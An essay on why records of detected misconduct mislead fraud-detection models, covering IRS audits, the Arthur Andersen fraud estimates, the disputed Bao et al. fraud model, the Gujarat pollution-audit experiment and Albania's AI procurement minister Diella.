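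Random audits can miss evasion through offshore accounts. From 2008 the United States pressed foreign banks for records and offered lighter treatment to taxpayers who declared hidden accounts. This gave researchers a list of people who had probably been evading tax. Of those who first reported a foreign account between 2009 and 2011, 187 had already been randomly audited, and examiners had spotted the missing reports in fewer than five cases. Examiners did not routinely check for such reports before 2009, but of 41 people audited after the checks began, they again caught fewer than five.

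Private businesses are the other reason. The owners of many American firms pay the firm's tax on their own returns, and examiners auditing those returns usually accepted the firm's reported profit. Separate random audits of such firms found that they left out about 20% of their net income, five times as much as the audits of individuals had detected in income from such firms.

Allowing for both raises the top 1%'s share of all unreported income from 11% to somewhere between 20% and 44%. The range is wide because so little is known. Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a shell company costs about the same to set up whether it hides $10,000 or $10 million, so only the rich find it worthwhile. The rich also face more audits, which gives them another reason to conceal income.

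A model that learns from these audits will therefore treat the most sophisticated evaders as honest. Black and colleagues found that a target based on the amount owed shifts audits towards the rich, but this finding probably understates how much unpaid tax is there. More thorough random audits could find some of it. In an IRS pilot, two teams reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million, and the specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally found different problems from the examiners who carry out the random audits.

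### Audit selection in 2025 and 2026

GAO reports that the IRS's random audit sample fell from about 14,200 returns for 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, and the IRS now plans on about 4,000 a year. AI models first helped choose these returns for the 2019 tax year, when they selected half of a sample of 8,000, and the IRS has used them for the whole sample since the 2020 tax year. For 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns at random from groups defined partly by how much auditing them could improve the models, which is a form of exploration. It picked the other 2,500 because they were likely to owe a lot. Only the 1,500 represent all taxpayers, and if the two designs were equally efficient, an estimate from them would have a margin of error about three times as wide as one from 14,200.

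The results also arrive late. In October 2023 the IRS did not yet have complete data from the random audits for 2019. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that old audits alone can never establish how common fraud is today, because the same records fit a world in which all the current cases are fraudulent and one in which none are. An analyst has to assume a limit on how fast fraud can change:

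current error rate ≤ error rate in past audits + yearly limit on change × age of the audits

Suppose an office is willing to leave a type of return unaudited if at most 5% are wrong, and assumes that the error rate rises by no more than half a percentage point a year. If its latest audits are four years old, it would need to have found an error rate of 3% or less, and somewhat lower still to allow for chance. If the rate could rise by 1.25 points a year, even finding no errors in those audits would not be enough.

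Other new IRS models do not learn from past audits. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury inspector general who oversees the agency, describes models that look for unusual combinations of figures in current returns. This avoids the loop in which a model learns from its own choices, but taxpayers write the returns, so a common form of cheating can look normal. In the random audits that Guyton and colleagues studied, sole proprietors had left out 37% of their business income, so a model that learns what a typical sole proprietor reports will learn figures that are too low.

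TIGTA recommended that the IRS feed audit results back into these models, for example by no longer suggesting issues that repeatedly turn up nothing. The IRS agreed to do this if it has the staff. The advice is sensible, but using results only from audits that the models suggested would recreate the problem of the office that never went back to C. TIGTA also wants the IRS to study productive issues that examiners added themselves, which would help a little. In a pilot, one new model for choosing individual returns raised more tax per hour than the existing method, but more of its audits ended with no change, much as in Black and colleagues' experiment. By May 2025 the IRS had not decided whether to use the new model, and it had no process for testing whether the models already in use were better than what they replaced.

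The IRS's examination and collection staff grew from 20,098 in fiscal year 2023 to 27,217 a year later, then fell to 19,612 in 2025, according to the tax news site Taxgirl (2026). Audits of taxpayers with incomes above $400,000 rose from roughly 35,000 to 58,000 between 2023 and 2024, while audits of people below that level fell. Audits of both groups fell in 2025, when the IRS closed 497,621 audits, according to its *Compliance presence*. In a model trained on those files, high-income evasion would appear to rise and fall with the agency's staffing, even if taxpayers' behavior had not changed.

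## Arthur Andersen's collapse: estimating the fraud nobody found

Researchers who study fraud by listed companies have no random audits to draw on, and usually see only the frauds that are exposed. The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 gave them a way to estimate how many stay hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. A court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, and its clients had to find new auditors, though the verdict was later overturned on appeal. The new auditors had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, as did journalists and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares the frauds exposed at these companies with those exposed elsewhere.

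### The estimate in round numbers

Suppose 1,000 companies had used Andersen and another 1,000 had used other auditors. After the collapse, old frauds come to light at 30 of the former Andersen clients and at 10 of the others. In each group,

share exposed = share committing fraud × detection rate

Dividing the equation for the other companies by the one for Andersen's clients gives

10 / 30 = (fraud share, others × detection rate, others) / (fraud share, Andersen × detection rate, Andersen)

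Dyck and colleagues assume that fraud was equally common in both groups, so the fraud shares cancel. They also assume that every fraud at the former Andersen clients surfaced, so the detection rate there is 1. That leaves a normal detection rate of 10/30, or one-third. The 10 frauds exposed at the other companies therefore imply 30 in all, or fraud at 3% of those companies.

The same counts give a different answer if an assumption is wrong.

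| What was true of Andersen's clients | Normal detection rate | Share of other companies committing fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 33% | 3% |
| Only half of their frauds surfaced | 17% | 6% |
| They had committed fraud twice as often as other companies | 67% | 1.5% |
| A third of the accusations against them were unfounded | 50% | 2% |

### What surfaced by the end of 2003

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred these frauds. They used four measures, and the counts below are calculated from the totals and ratios they report.

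| What came to light | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Misconduct in an enforcement release | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |
| Accounts restated, other than for clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in a shareholder lawsuit | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |

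Enforcement releases are notices in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, announces action over false accounts or bad audits.

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of the detection rate is 33%, with a margin from 24% to 45%. It pools the first and third measures, because auditors are best placed to find those problems. But 168 of the 189 events it uses are restatements, which they say do not measure fraud. The figure for fraud exposed by auditors is based on seven Andersen clients, and would have been 41% if there had been five.

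In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a fraud that later led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing by a detection rate of 33% gives the headline estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year, with a margin from 7% to 14%. The lawsuits' own detection rate of 47% would give 7%. Dyck and colleagues prefer the lower rate because a new auditor would be unlikely to discover something like the price fixing that Sotheby's, the auction house, failed to disclose to its shareholders. That is reasonable, but it requires assuming that such frauds surface as often as accounting errors do. The choice of measures matters a good deal. In a draft of the same study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) put the detection rate at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven.

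### Testing the assumptions

Andersen's clients were about as large and profitable as other companies, but they had more debt and included more utilities (21%, against 10% elsewhere) and fewer banks. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures of fraud for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients had cheated more. However, four of the measures count only exposed fraud, so they could look equal even if Andersen's clients had cheated more often and been caught less often. The other four use scores that estimate manipulation from a company's accounts. These are better evidence, although researchers built the scores from frauds that had been caught.

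Dyck and colleagues also repeated the analysis leaving out one industry or region at a time, and most results barely changed. But without communications and transport companies, the detection rate for fraud exposed by auditors doubled to 59%, and chance could then explain the gap between the groups. An earlier study had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, Enron's home city, than among clients of its rivals there. When Dyck and colleagues matched Texan companies by industry, size and finances, they found no such difference.

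They also checked 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. The two groups then had similar rates of enforcement releases and restatements. Former Andersen clients still faced more lawsuits, but the difference could easily be chance. This makes it less likely that these companies were in unusually fraud-prone businesses. It is weak evidence on whether Andersen had been more lenient with its clients, because they had new auditors by then.

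The assumption that every fraud surfaced is almost certainly false, as Dyck and colleagues accept. By one estimate, the Andersen partner in charge moved to the new audit firm and kept the client in a quarter of cases. Enron's collapse also made people more suspicious of companies that had never used Andersen, which would raise their detection rate above normal. Both problems make the estimated detection rate too high and the estimate of hidden fraud too low, so Dyck and colleagues call their 10% a lower bound.

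Scrutiny may also have led to accusations where there was no fraud, which would make the estimate too high. Every lawsuit Dyck and colleagues counted ended in a settlement, so no court established that anyone had meant to deceive. Lawyers may have been quicker to sue a former Andersen client, and a nervous new auditor may have insisted on changing an accounting judgement that it would have accepted from another company. Dyck and colleagues left out lawsuits that courts dismissed and those that settled for less than $3 million, which should remove the weakest. For restatements, they excluded only clerical errors. If a third of the cases in the extra-scrutinized group did not involve fraud, the detection rate would be 50% and the share of companies committing fraud about 7%. The 10% estimate is a lower bound only if such cases were rare.

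### Modelling fraud and detection separately

Events like Andersen's collapse are rare, so economists also try to separate fraud from detection with statistics alone. Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, set out the approach that the IRS now uses to estimate what its examiners miss. Wang (2013), in *Corporate Securities Fraud*, applied the same idea to listed companies. In simplified form, a company with features x

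commits fraud if a₀ + a·x + u > 0

gets caught, if it has committed fraud, when b₀ + b·x + v > 0

where u and v stand for everything the analyst cannot see. The records identify only companies for which both conditions hold.

Wang (2005) showed in *Securities Fraud* that a feature of a company can affect the chance of committing fraud and the chance of getting caught in opposite directions, so a single equation for exposed fraud can mislead. Suppose 10% of companies that newspapers follow closely commit fraud and half of those get caught, while 20% of obscure companies commit fraud and a quarter of those get caught. Exposed fraud is 5% in both groups, so press coverage would seem to make no difference.

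To estimate the rates of fraud and detection separately from one observed rate, the model needs one feature that affects only whether fraud is committed and another that affects only whether it is detected. Suitable features are hard to find. For example, employees in some industries can earn a reward for exposing misconduct, which should raise detection, but managers there may also cheat less because they fear exposure. The model also assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution.

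Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, tested Wang's model on 2,000 simulated cases. The model was very accurate when the data had the shape it assumed, but it badly misjudged how likely companies were to cheat when the true relationships were curved. An analyst cannot run this check on real companies, because nobody knows which of the uncaught ones cheated.

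Hahn and colleagues state their assumptions about detection and vary them. They used 25,889 yearly records of profitable American companies from 2004 to 2010, of which 0.5% had led to an enforcement release. They assumed the SEC catches 30% of cheats on average, and more where the press pays attention or employees can earn rewards. If every cheat faced the same 30% risk, 1.7% of the records would involve misconduct. In their model the risk varies, so a case caught where detection is unlikely represents many that the SEC missed. Across eight versions of the model, the estimated share of records involving misconduct never exceeded 15%.

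This agrees with the Andersen estimate but does not independently support it, because the 30% detection rate is an assumption. Hahn and colleagues point out that different methods will reach similar answers to the extent that they assume similar detection rates. A model by Zakolyukina (2018), which Dyck and colleagues cite, estimates that the detection rate is only 6% and that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts.

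The Andersen estimate relies on an event that raised detection in one group of companies, and researchers can partly check its assumptions against other evidence about those companies. The two-equation model relies on assumptions about which features matter and how random factors behave. These are much harder to check, but the model estimates a separate chance of detection for each company. The Andersen method gives only averages, though these show that fraud is detected more often at large companies than at smaller ones. Among companies that had not used Andersen, about 0.5% of smaller ones and 2% of large ones faced a shareholder lawsuit. The implied detection rates are 29% and 47%, so the true shares committing fraud would be about 1.7% and 4.2%. A model trained on lawsuits would therefore treat large companies as four times as likely as smaller ones to commit fraud, when the estimated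 ratio is about two and a half.

### A model trained on enforcement releases

Most research on accounting fraud takes its fraud labels from the SEC, according to *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement*, by Yust, Donelson and colleagues. In 2020 Yang Bao, Bin Ke and three co-authors published a prominent machine-learning model that uses such labels in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. They explain on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) that they used only financial data so that anyone could apply the model cheaply to any listed company.

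The model uses 28 items from a company's annual accounts, such as inventories and total debt. Its algorithm, RUSBoost, builds decision trees in sequence, like the Brazilian budget model. Because fraud is rare, it trains each tree on a sample with most of the honest examples removed. The data contain 146,045 yearly records, and the SEC's releases mark 964 of them, or 0.7%, as fraudulent. For each year from 2003 to 2008, the researchers trained the model on records at least two years older and flagged the 1% of companies with the highest scores. Of about 355 flagged records, 16 matched a release, compared with nine for an older logit model.

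Of the 355 records the model flagged, 16 were known frauds, a hit rate of about 4.5%, but some of the other 339 may be frauds that nobody found. If a third of all frauds are discovered, whatever their type, the flagged records would include about 48 frauds, or 14%. The true number would be lower if the model had mainly learned to recognize the kinds of fraud that get caught, a problem that also affects detectors trained on convicted cartels.

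The labels also depend on the SEC's choices. Between 2001 and 2014 it issued an average of 54 releases a year, while shareholders filed 220 class actions. Gow notes in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (2022) that no release specifically targeted Enron, perhaps because the company went bankrupt so quickly. The one related release in the data concerns Citigroup, which had helped Enron make its accounts look better. Bao and his co-authors ended their main test in 2008 because the SEC then began to pursue less accounting fraud, leaving more of it unlabelled. Yust and colleagues find that adding private lawsuits to the SEC's cases improves research on fraud. Lawsuits capture frauds that the SEC passed over, but not those that nobody exposed, and they are biased towards large companies.

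### The same fraud in training and testing

Accounting frauds often last several years, so the same fraud can appear in both the training and the test data, as happened with the random splits of Swiss tenders and Brazilian budgets. Bao and his co-authors wrote that, to avoid this, they had relabelled a fraud's training years as honest when it spanned both periods.

Stephen Walker, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, found that this had not happened in every case. His *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021) shows that 17 of the 413 fraud cases had two identification numbers, because the researchers had split a case in two when a record in the middle was missing from their sample. The car-parts maker Delphi, for example, misstated its accounts from 2000 to 2004. It had one number in the training data and another in the test data, so the computer treated the misstatements as two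 separate frauds and left the training years labelled as fraudulent. These 17 cases supplied 10 of the model's 16 hits. When Walker restored the original numbers, the hits fell to nine and the hit rate to 2.5%, slightly below the 2.6% reported for the logit model.

In *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* (2021), Bao, Ke and colleagues replied that the issue did not change their conclusions and that Walker should have readjusted the number of trees after changing the labels. In *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (2021), Walker pointed out that this readjustment raised the hits only from nine to ten. In Bao and his co-authors' own new figures, the older model scored higher, 0.0273 to 0.0237, on the measure they had called most useful to regulators, which rewards a model for putting real cases near the top of its list.

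In 2022 they published an erratum, which attributed the problem to a coding error that had left about 10% of the spanning cases unchanged.

| 2003–2008 | New model, as published in 2020 | New model, after the erratum | Older logit model, after the erratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent records among the top 1% | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Score for the top of the list | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.723 | 0.671 |

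The new model still ranks companies better overall, as measured by AUC. But a regulator can investigate only the companies near the top, where a lead of two cases in six years could easily be luck. The erratum stressed the years 2003 to 2005, for which the new model did better. Gow objects that the 2020 article made 2003 to 2008 its main test, and argues for retracting the article and publishing a corrected version. Walker, in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, insists that the fault lay in how the researchers numbered the cases, not in their code. Walker also asked the journal to investigate possible misconduct. In June 2023 the journal closed the case after reviewers judged that misconduct had not been definitively established. Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, complains that the journal never explained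 how the problem arose. Klein edits a different journal, which published Walker's critiques.

Even the corrected test gives the model some hindsight. The SEC announced its action against Delphi in 2006, so that label was not available from a release to anyone training a model in 2003. The same is true of many frauds that had ended before the test began. Bao and his co-authors left a gap of two years because, they said, frauds take about that long to first come to light. Gow notes that their 2015 draft gave the average delay before an enforcement release as five years. A realistic test would treat a record as fraudulent only if the SEC had said so by the date of the prediction, which would leave the model with far fewer recent examples of fraud.

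Fraud labels differ widely between countries. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) counts 6,790 frauds in 48,746 yearly records of Chinese listed companies. That is 14%, about twenty times the American share, and much of the gap probably comes from what each regulator chooses to pursue. In the United States, researchers still rely on the SEC's choices. *AuditFraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether accounts are fraudulent, matches SEC enforcement releases to the companies' filings, so a system could score well on it and miss the kinds of fraud that never lead to a release.

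## Gujarat and Albania: when inspectors and officials are part of the problem

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, as Enron did with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Anyone with the right equipment can check a pollution reading by measuring the chimney again, which isn't possible with Enron's audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in an experiment run with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

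### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to visit in three seasons, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. In the year before the experiment, it cut off about 10% of the plants in the study.

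But a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor and agree with the auditor beforehand on the report's contents. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges, which never audit plants of this kind, then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings, from 35,000 rupees for the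 least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of those plants, without having told the auditors that this might happen.

### What the auditors wrote and what the colleges measured

The table compares the two sets of readings. Particulates are the soot and dust in boiler smoke. The last two rows cover eight air and water pollutants.

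| | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: particulates above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system: particulates at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system: particulates at 75% to 100% of the limit | 39% | 14% |
| Old system: all readings within the limit | 85% | 56% |
| New system: all readings within the limit | 67% | 62% |

The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good. If plants had really aimed just below the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there as well. The auditors also reported readings just below the limit for some plants that were far below it, probably because inventing a number cost less than taking a measurement.

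A more innocent explanation, that plants prepared for audits, can account for only a small part of the gap. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, while the colleges came unannounced. But plants under the new system also knew the date, and their gap was only about 5 percentage points, compared with 29 under the old one.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The new system therefore did not simply attract more honest auditors, and knowing which firm wrote a report would help an analyst little in deciding whether to trust it.

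The particulate figures come from only 74 plants under the old system, so the 59% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The researchers also favoured plants whose auditors worked under both systems, so the sample may not represent all the plants. Roughly 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were more likely not to file.

### Pollution fell at the dirtiest plants

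About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, so the improvement came from plants far above the limit.

A few extreme readings account for part of this. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. The pattern also fits the penalties, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

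The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new system.

### What a model would learn from the original reports

Among 1,000 plants that match the particulate figures, 590 exceed the limit, but the auditors report only 70. A plant would hardly pay for a false accusation, so we can assume those 70 reports are correct. The other 520 polluters then have clean reports, which means 56% of the 930 clean reports are wrong.

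A model that reproduced these labels perfectly would score 100% on any reports held back for testing, but it would be right about only 480 plants, the 70 reported polluters and the 410 clean ones. Calling every plant a polluter would be right 590 times. As with the Brazilian audits, more reports of the same kind would not help.

As with undetected cartels, the model's ranking of plants would still be useful if every polluter had the same chance of getting a false report. That is unlikely, because plants with more to lose will pay more for a clean report. In this invented example, plants with old boilers are dirtier and also buy more false reports.

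| | Old boilers | New boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 500 | 500 |
| Really above the limit | 400 (80%) | 190 (38%) |
| Reported above the limit | 20 (4%) | 50 (10%) |
| Above the limit in 100 random repeat measurements | 80 | 38 |

A model trained on the reports would rate new boilers two and a half times as risky as old ones, although they are actually less than half as risky. A regulator that used the model to plan inspections would send its staff to the cleaner plants.

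### Estimating the error from a small sample

A hundred repeat measurements of each kind of plant are enough to correct this ranking, with a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. For a single overall figure, the regulator could do even less work and remeasure only some of the plants with clean reports. If e is the share of clean reports that are false, then

share of plants above the limit = 0.07 + 0.93 × e

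Without repeat measurements, e could be anything from 0 to 1, and the true share of polluting plants could be anything from 7% to 100%. Suppose the regulator randomly picks 100 of the 930 clean reports, measures those plants again, and finds 56 above the limit. Then e is about 0.56, and the true share is 59%, give or take 9 points.

The regulator could also train a model on the repeat measurements, with the auditors' readings as an input. The model might then learn that a reading just below the limit is a warning sign. This would work only until auditors heard about it, because they could easily invent lower numbers. Small samples also limit how finely a model can distinguish between plants. If the regulator divides 100 measurements among 20 kinds of plant, it has five for each, too few to learn much about any kind.

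### If the second team takes bribes too

All of this assumes that the repeat measurements are honest. Suppose that 400 of the 520 polluters with false reports also pay the second team for clean readings. If that team visited all 930 plants with clean reports, it would report only 120 above the limit, and the estimated share of polluters would fall from 59% to 19%. The auditors would also look more accurate, because their reports would agree with the second team's at 880 of the 1,000 plants, compared with only 480 if the team were honest.

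If the second team were bribed, paying auditors for accuracy would penalize honest ones. An auditor who correctly reported a violation that the team denied would count as inaccurate, and could earn 35,000 rupees instead of 52,500.

The overlap between two unreliable teams' findings can show how much both have missed if their failures are unrelated. Suppose the auditors find 70 of the 590 polluters and a second team finds 300, with about 36 on both lists. The second team has found roughly half of the auditors' 70, so it has probably found about half of all the polluters, which gives a total of 70 × 300 / 36, or about 583. But if the same plants bribe both teams, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the second team finds 190 polluters, including all 70 on the auditors' list. The same calculation then gives a total of 190, as if the second team had missed none.

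Random selection doesn't solve this problem, just as it doesn't solve the problem of bribed tax examiners. The Gujarat design made a second bribe hard to arrange, because the college teams came unannounced and had no other business with these plants. The teams also found many violations, so plants cannot have bribed most of them. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results could weaken if the teams began to collude with the auditors.

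Rahman (2012) makes a theoretical proposal that may help here, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For example, a regulator could secretly include a water sample with a known level of pollution among those sent to a laboratory. This would test the laboratory but not the person who collects the samples.

The state adopted part of the design. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is a research centre that promotes randomized trials.

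### A clean record from an inspector who seldom inspects

A firm can also have a clean record because nobody inspected it. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm and an inspector who interact repeatedly. In the model, some firms always comply, and others comply only when it is in their interest. Some inspectors can choose how hard to work, while others have the capacity to inspect only occasionally.

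In this model, a clean audit is some evidence that the firm is honest. A missed audit is no evidence about the firm, but it suggests to the firm that its inspector lacks capacity. Suppose an inspector without capacity audits in 5% of years and a capable one in at least 20%. A firm that initially sees a 20% chance that its inspector lacks capacity should raise that to at least 58% after ten years without an audit.

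After enough missed audits, a firm that complies only when that is in its interest will start to cheat, even if its inspector is capable and trying as hard as possible. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. His theorem covers only particular sequences of events and does not prove that firms will usually fall into the trap, because a single clean audit can interrupt the process. Nobody has tested the model on real inspections.

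The effect on labels does not depend on the firms' beliefs and follows from arithmetic. Suppose two inspectors each oversee 500 firms, 100 of which cheat every year. One inspector audits each firm in 5% of years and the other in 50%, and an audit of a cheating firm detects the cheating 80% of the time. The regulator removes any firm it catches.

| After five years | Inspector who audits 5% of years | Inspector who audits 50% of years |
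|---|---|---|
| Honest firms with a clean record | 400 | 400 |
| Cheating firms with a clean record | 82 | 8 |
| Share of clean records that belong to cheats | 17% | 2% |

An analyst with only a list of violations would treat all 890 clean records alike. Lukyanov points out that the data must also include audits that found nothing. A model could then use the number of audits behind each clean record to distinguish the two columns.

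Even the record that an audit took place can be false. In Gujarat, auditors filed complete reports on plants where they had probably not taken all the readings, so a missed audit was recorded as a clean one.

### Albania's AI minister

Software cannot take bribes, which makes it attractive as a replacement for corruptible officials. On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the country's minister for public procurement. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella's stated task is to assess every bid independently, so that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. DW reports that Rama is directly responsible for the virtual minister.

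There is still no public evidence that Diella decides anything in a tender. AlgorithmWatch noted in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that the government had not published how the software would work, but thought it would probably help to select bids. Almost a year after the announcement, IntelliNews reported in *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government notice online by September 2026, the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, which implies that it was not yet in regular use.

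Official statements since then have differed on how much of procurement AI will run. 24 Orë's *Rama* reported on 11 November 2026 that Rama's goal was a procurement process run entirely through AI. Six days later he presented a new system in which a central purchasing body will buy on behalf of ministries. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026) reported him as saying that everything passes through Diella. However, the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says that technology will support every step while decision-making "will remain human". This account is more specific than a headline and should carry more weight. It makes Diella an assistant to officials who can still be bribed or threatened. A second assistant, called Gjoni, is due to join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të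 ri virtual*.

### What prosecutors allege about the agency

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), an office under the prime minister's authority, developed Diella and runs e-Albania. In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organized crime announced that AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest.

Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the prosecutors have examined 19 AKSHI procurement procedures worth up to about 59 million euros. They allege that officials and businessmen chose the winners in advance and inflated the value of the tenders. They also allege that the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints, and in one case held a businessman against his will. IntelliNews, summarizing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project,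 reports that the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes.

No court has ruled on these accusations. By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had indicted nobody. They arrested the last wanted suspect on 26 August. A court had approved the seizure of assets worth more than 40 million euros, but an appeals court later overturned part of what the prosecutors had requested. The investigation was still open in mid-September, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Koha reported that Rama's response early in the year was "we have to wait and see".

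Some coverage does not clearly separate accusation from fact. Days after the arrests, Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) said the investigation had revealed a criminal group. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and nobody has published evidence that anyone tampered with it.

### Who controls the data, the rules and the flags

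Koha reports that AKSHI controls much of the state's online infrastructure, including Diella. Whatever the courts decide, an agency in that position could influence an automated detector without reprogramming it in any obvious way.

If the allegations are true, competitors withdrew complaints because they were afraid, and the files would show tenders that nobody disputed. A detector that counted complaints as a warning sign would rate those tenders as safer than honest ones in which a disappointed bidder objected. Tirana Times reports that prosecutors also accuse three other businessmen of sham participation in tenders, which would make the tenders look more competitive than they were. Some of AKSHI's procurement was classified as a state secret, so outside researchers could not have screened it.

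The rules are even easier to bend, because a small change can look like a technical improvement. The invented cartel that rigged a town's road contract submitted five bids, and the See-Gaster thresholds would flag it. If someone decided that the screen was only reliable for tenders with six or more bids, the cartel would never appear on the list. Good statistical reasons exist for such a cut-off, so an outsider could not tell from the rule alone why someone had chosen it. An insider could also leave the rule unchanged and tell favoured firms how to pass.

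Someone also has to receive the flags and act on them. Suppose a detector flags 40 tenders, 20 of which are rigged, and an insider deletes 15 of the correct flags to protect friends. Investigators receive 25 flags and confirm five, so the detector appears to be right 20% of the time, although it was actually right 50% of the time. If the agency then retrains it on the confirmed cases, it will learn to overlook the kind of rigging the insider was protecting. A false flag could also be used to remove an honest low bidder from a tender, perhaps more easily than a threat would.

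The Albanian government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. Audits will help only if the auditors are independent of the people who run the system, and if the log includes deleted flags and rule changes. The United Nations procurement office, UNOPS, has agreed to support the new central purchasing body for six months, but the published description of the agreement covers staff capacity, internal procedures and strategic purchasing, not independent checks on who wins contracts.

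Gujarat offers a more practical model, because its reform separated the people who had a stake in the result from those who chose, paid and checked the auditors. For tenders, a second institution could receive a copy of every bid as soon as the buyer opens it and run the same screen. A missing bid or a deleted flag would then show up as a difference between the two sets of results. Investigators from outside the procurement system could also examine a random sample of the tenders that neither institution flagged.
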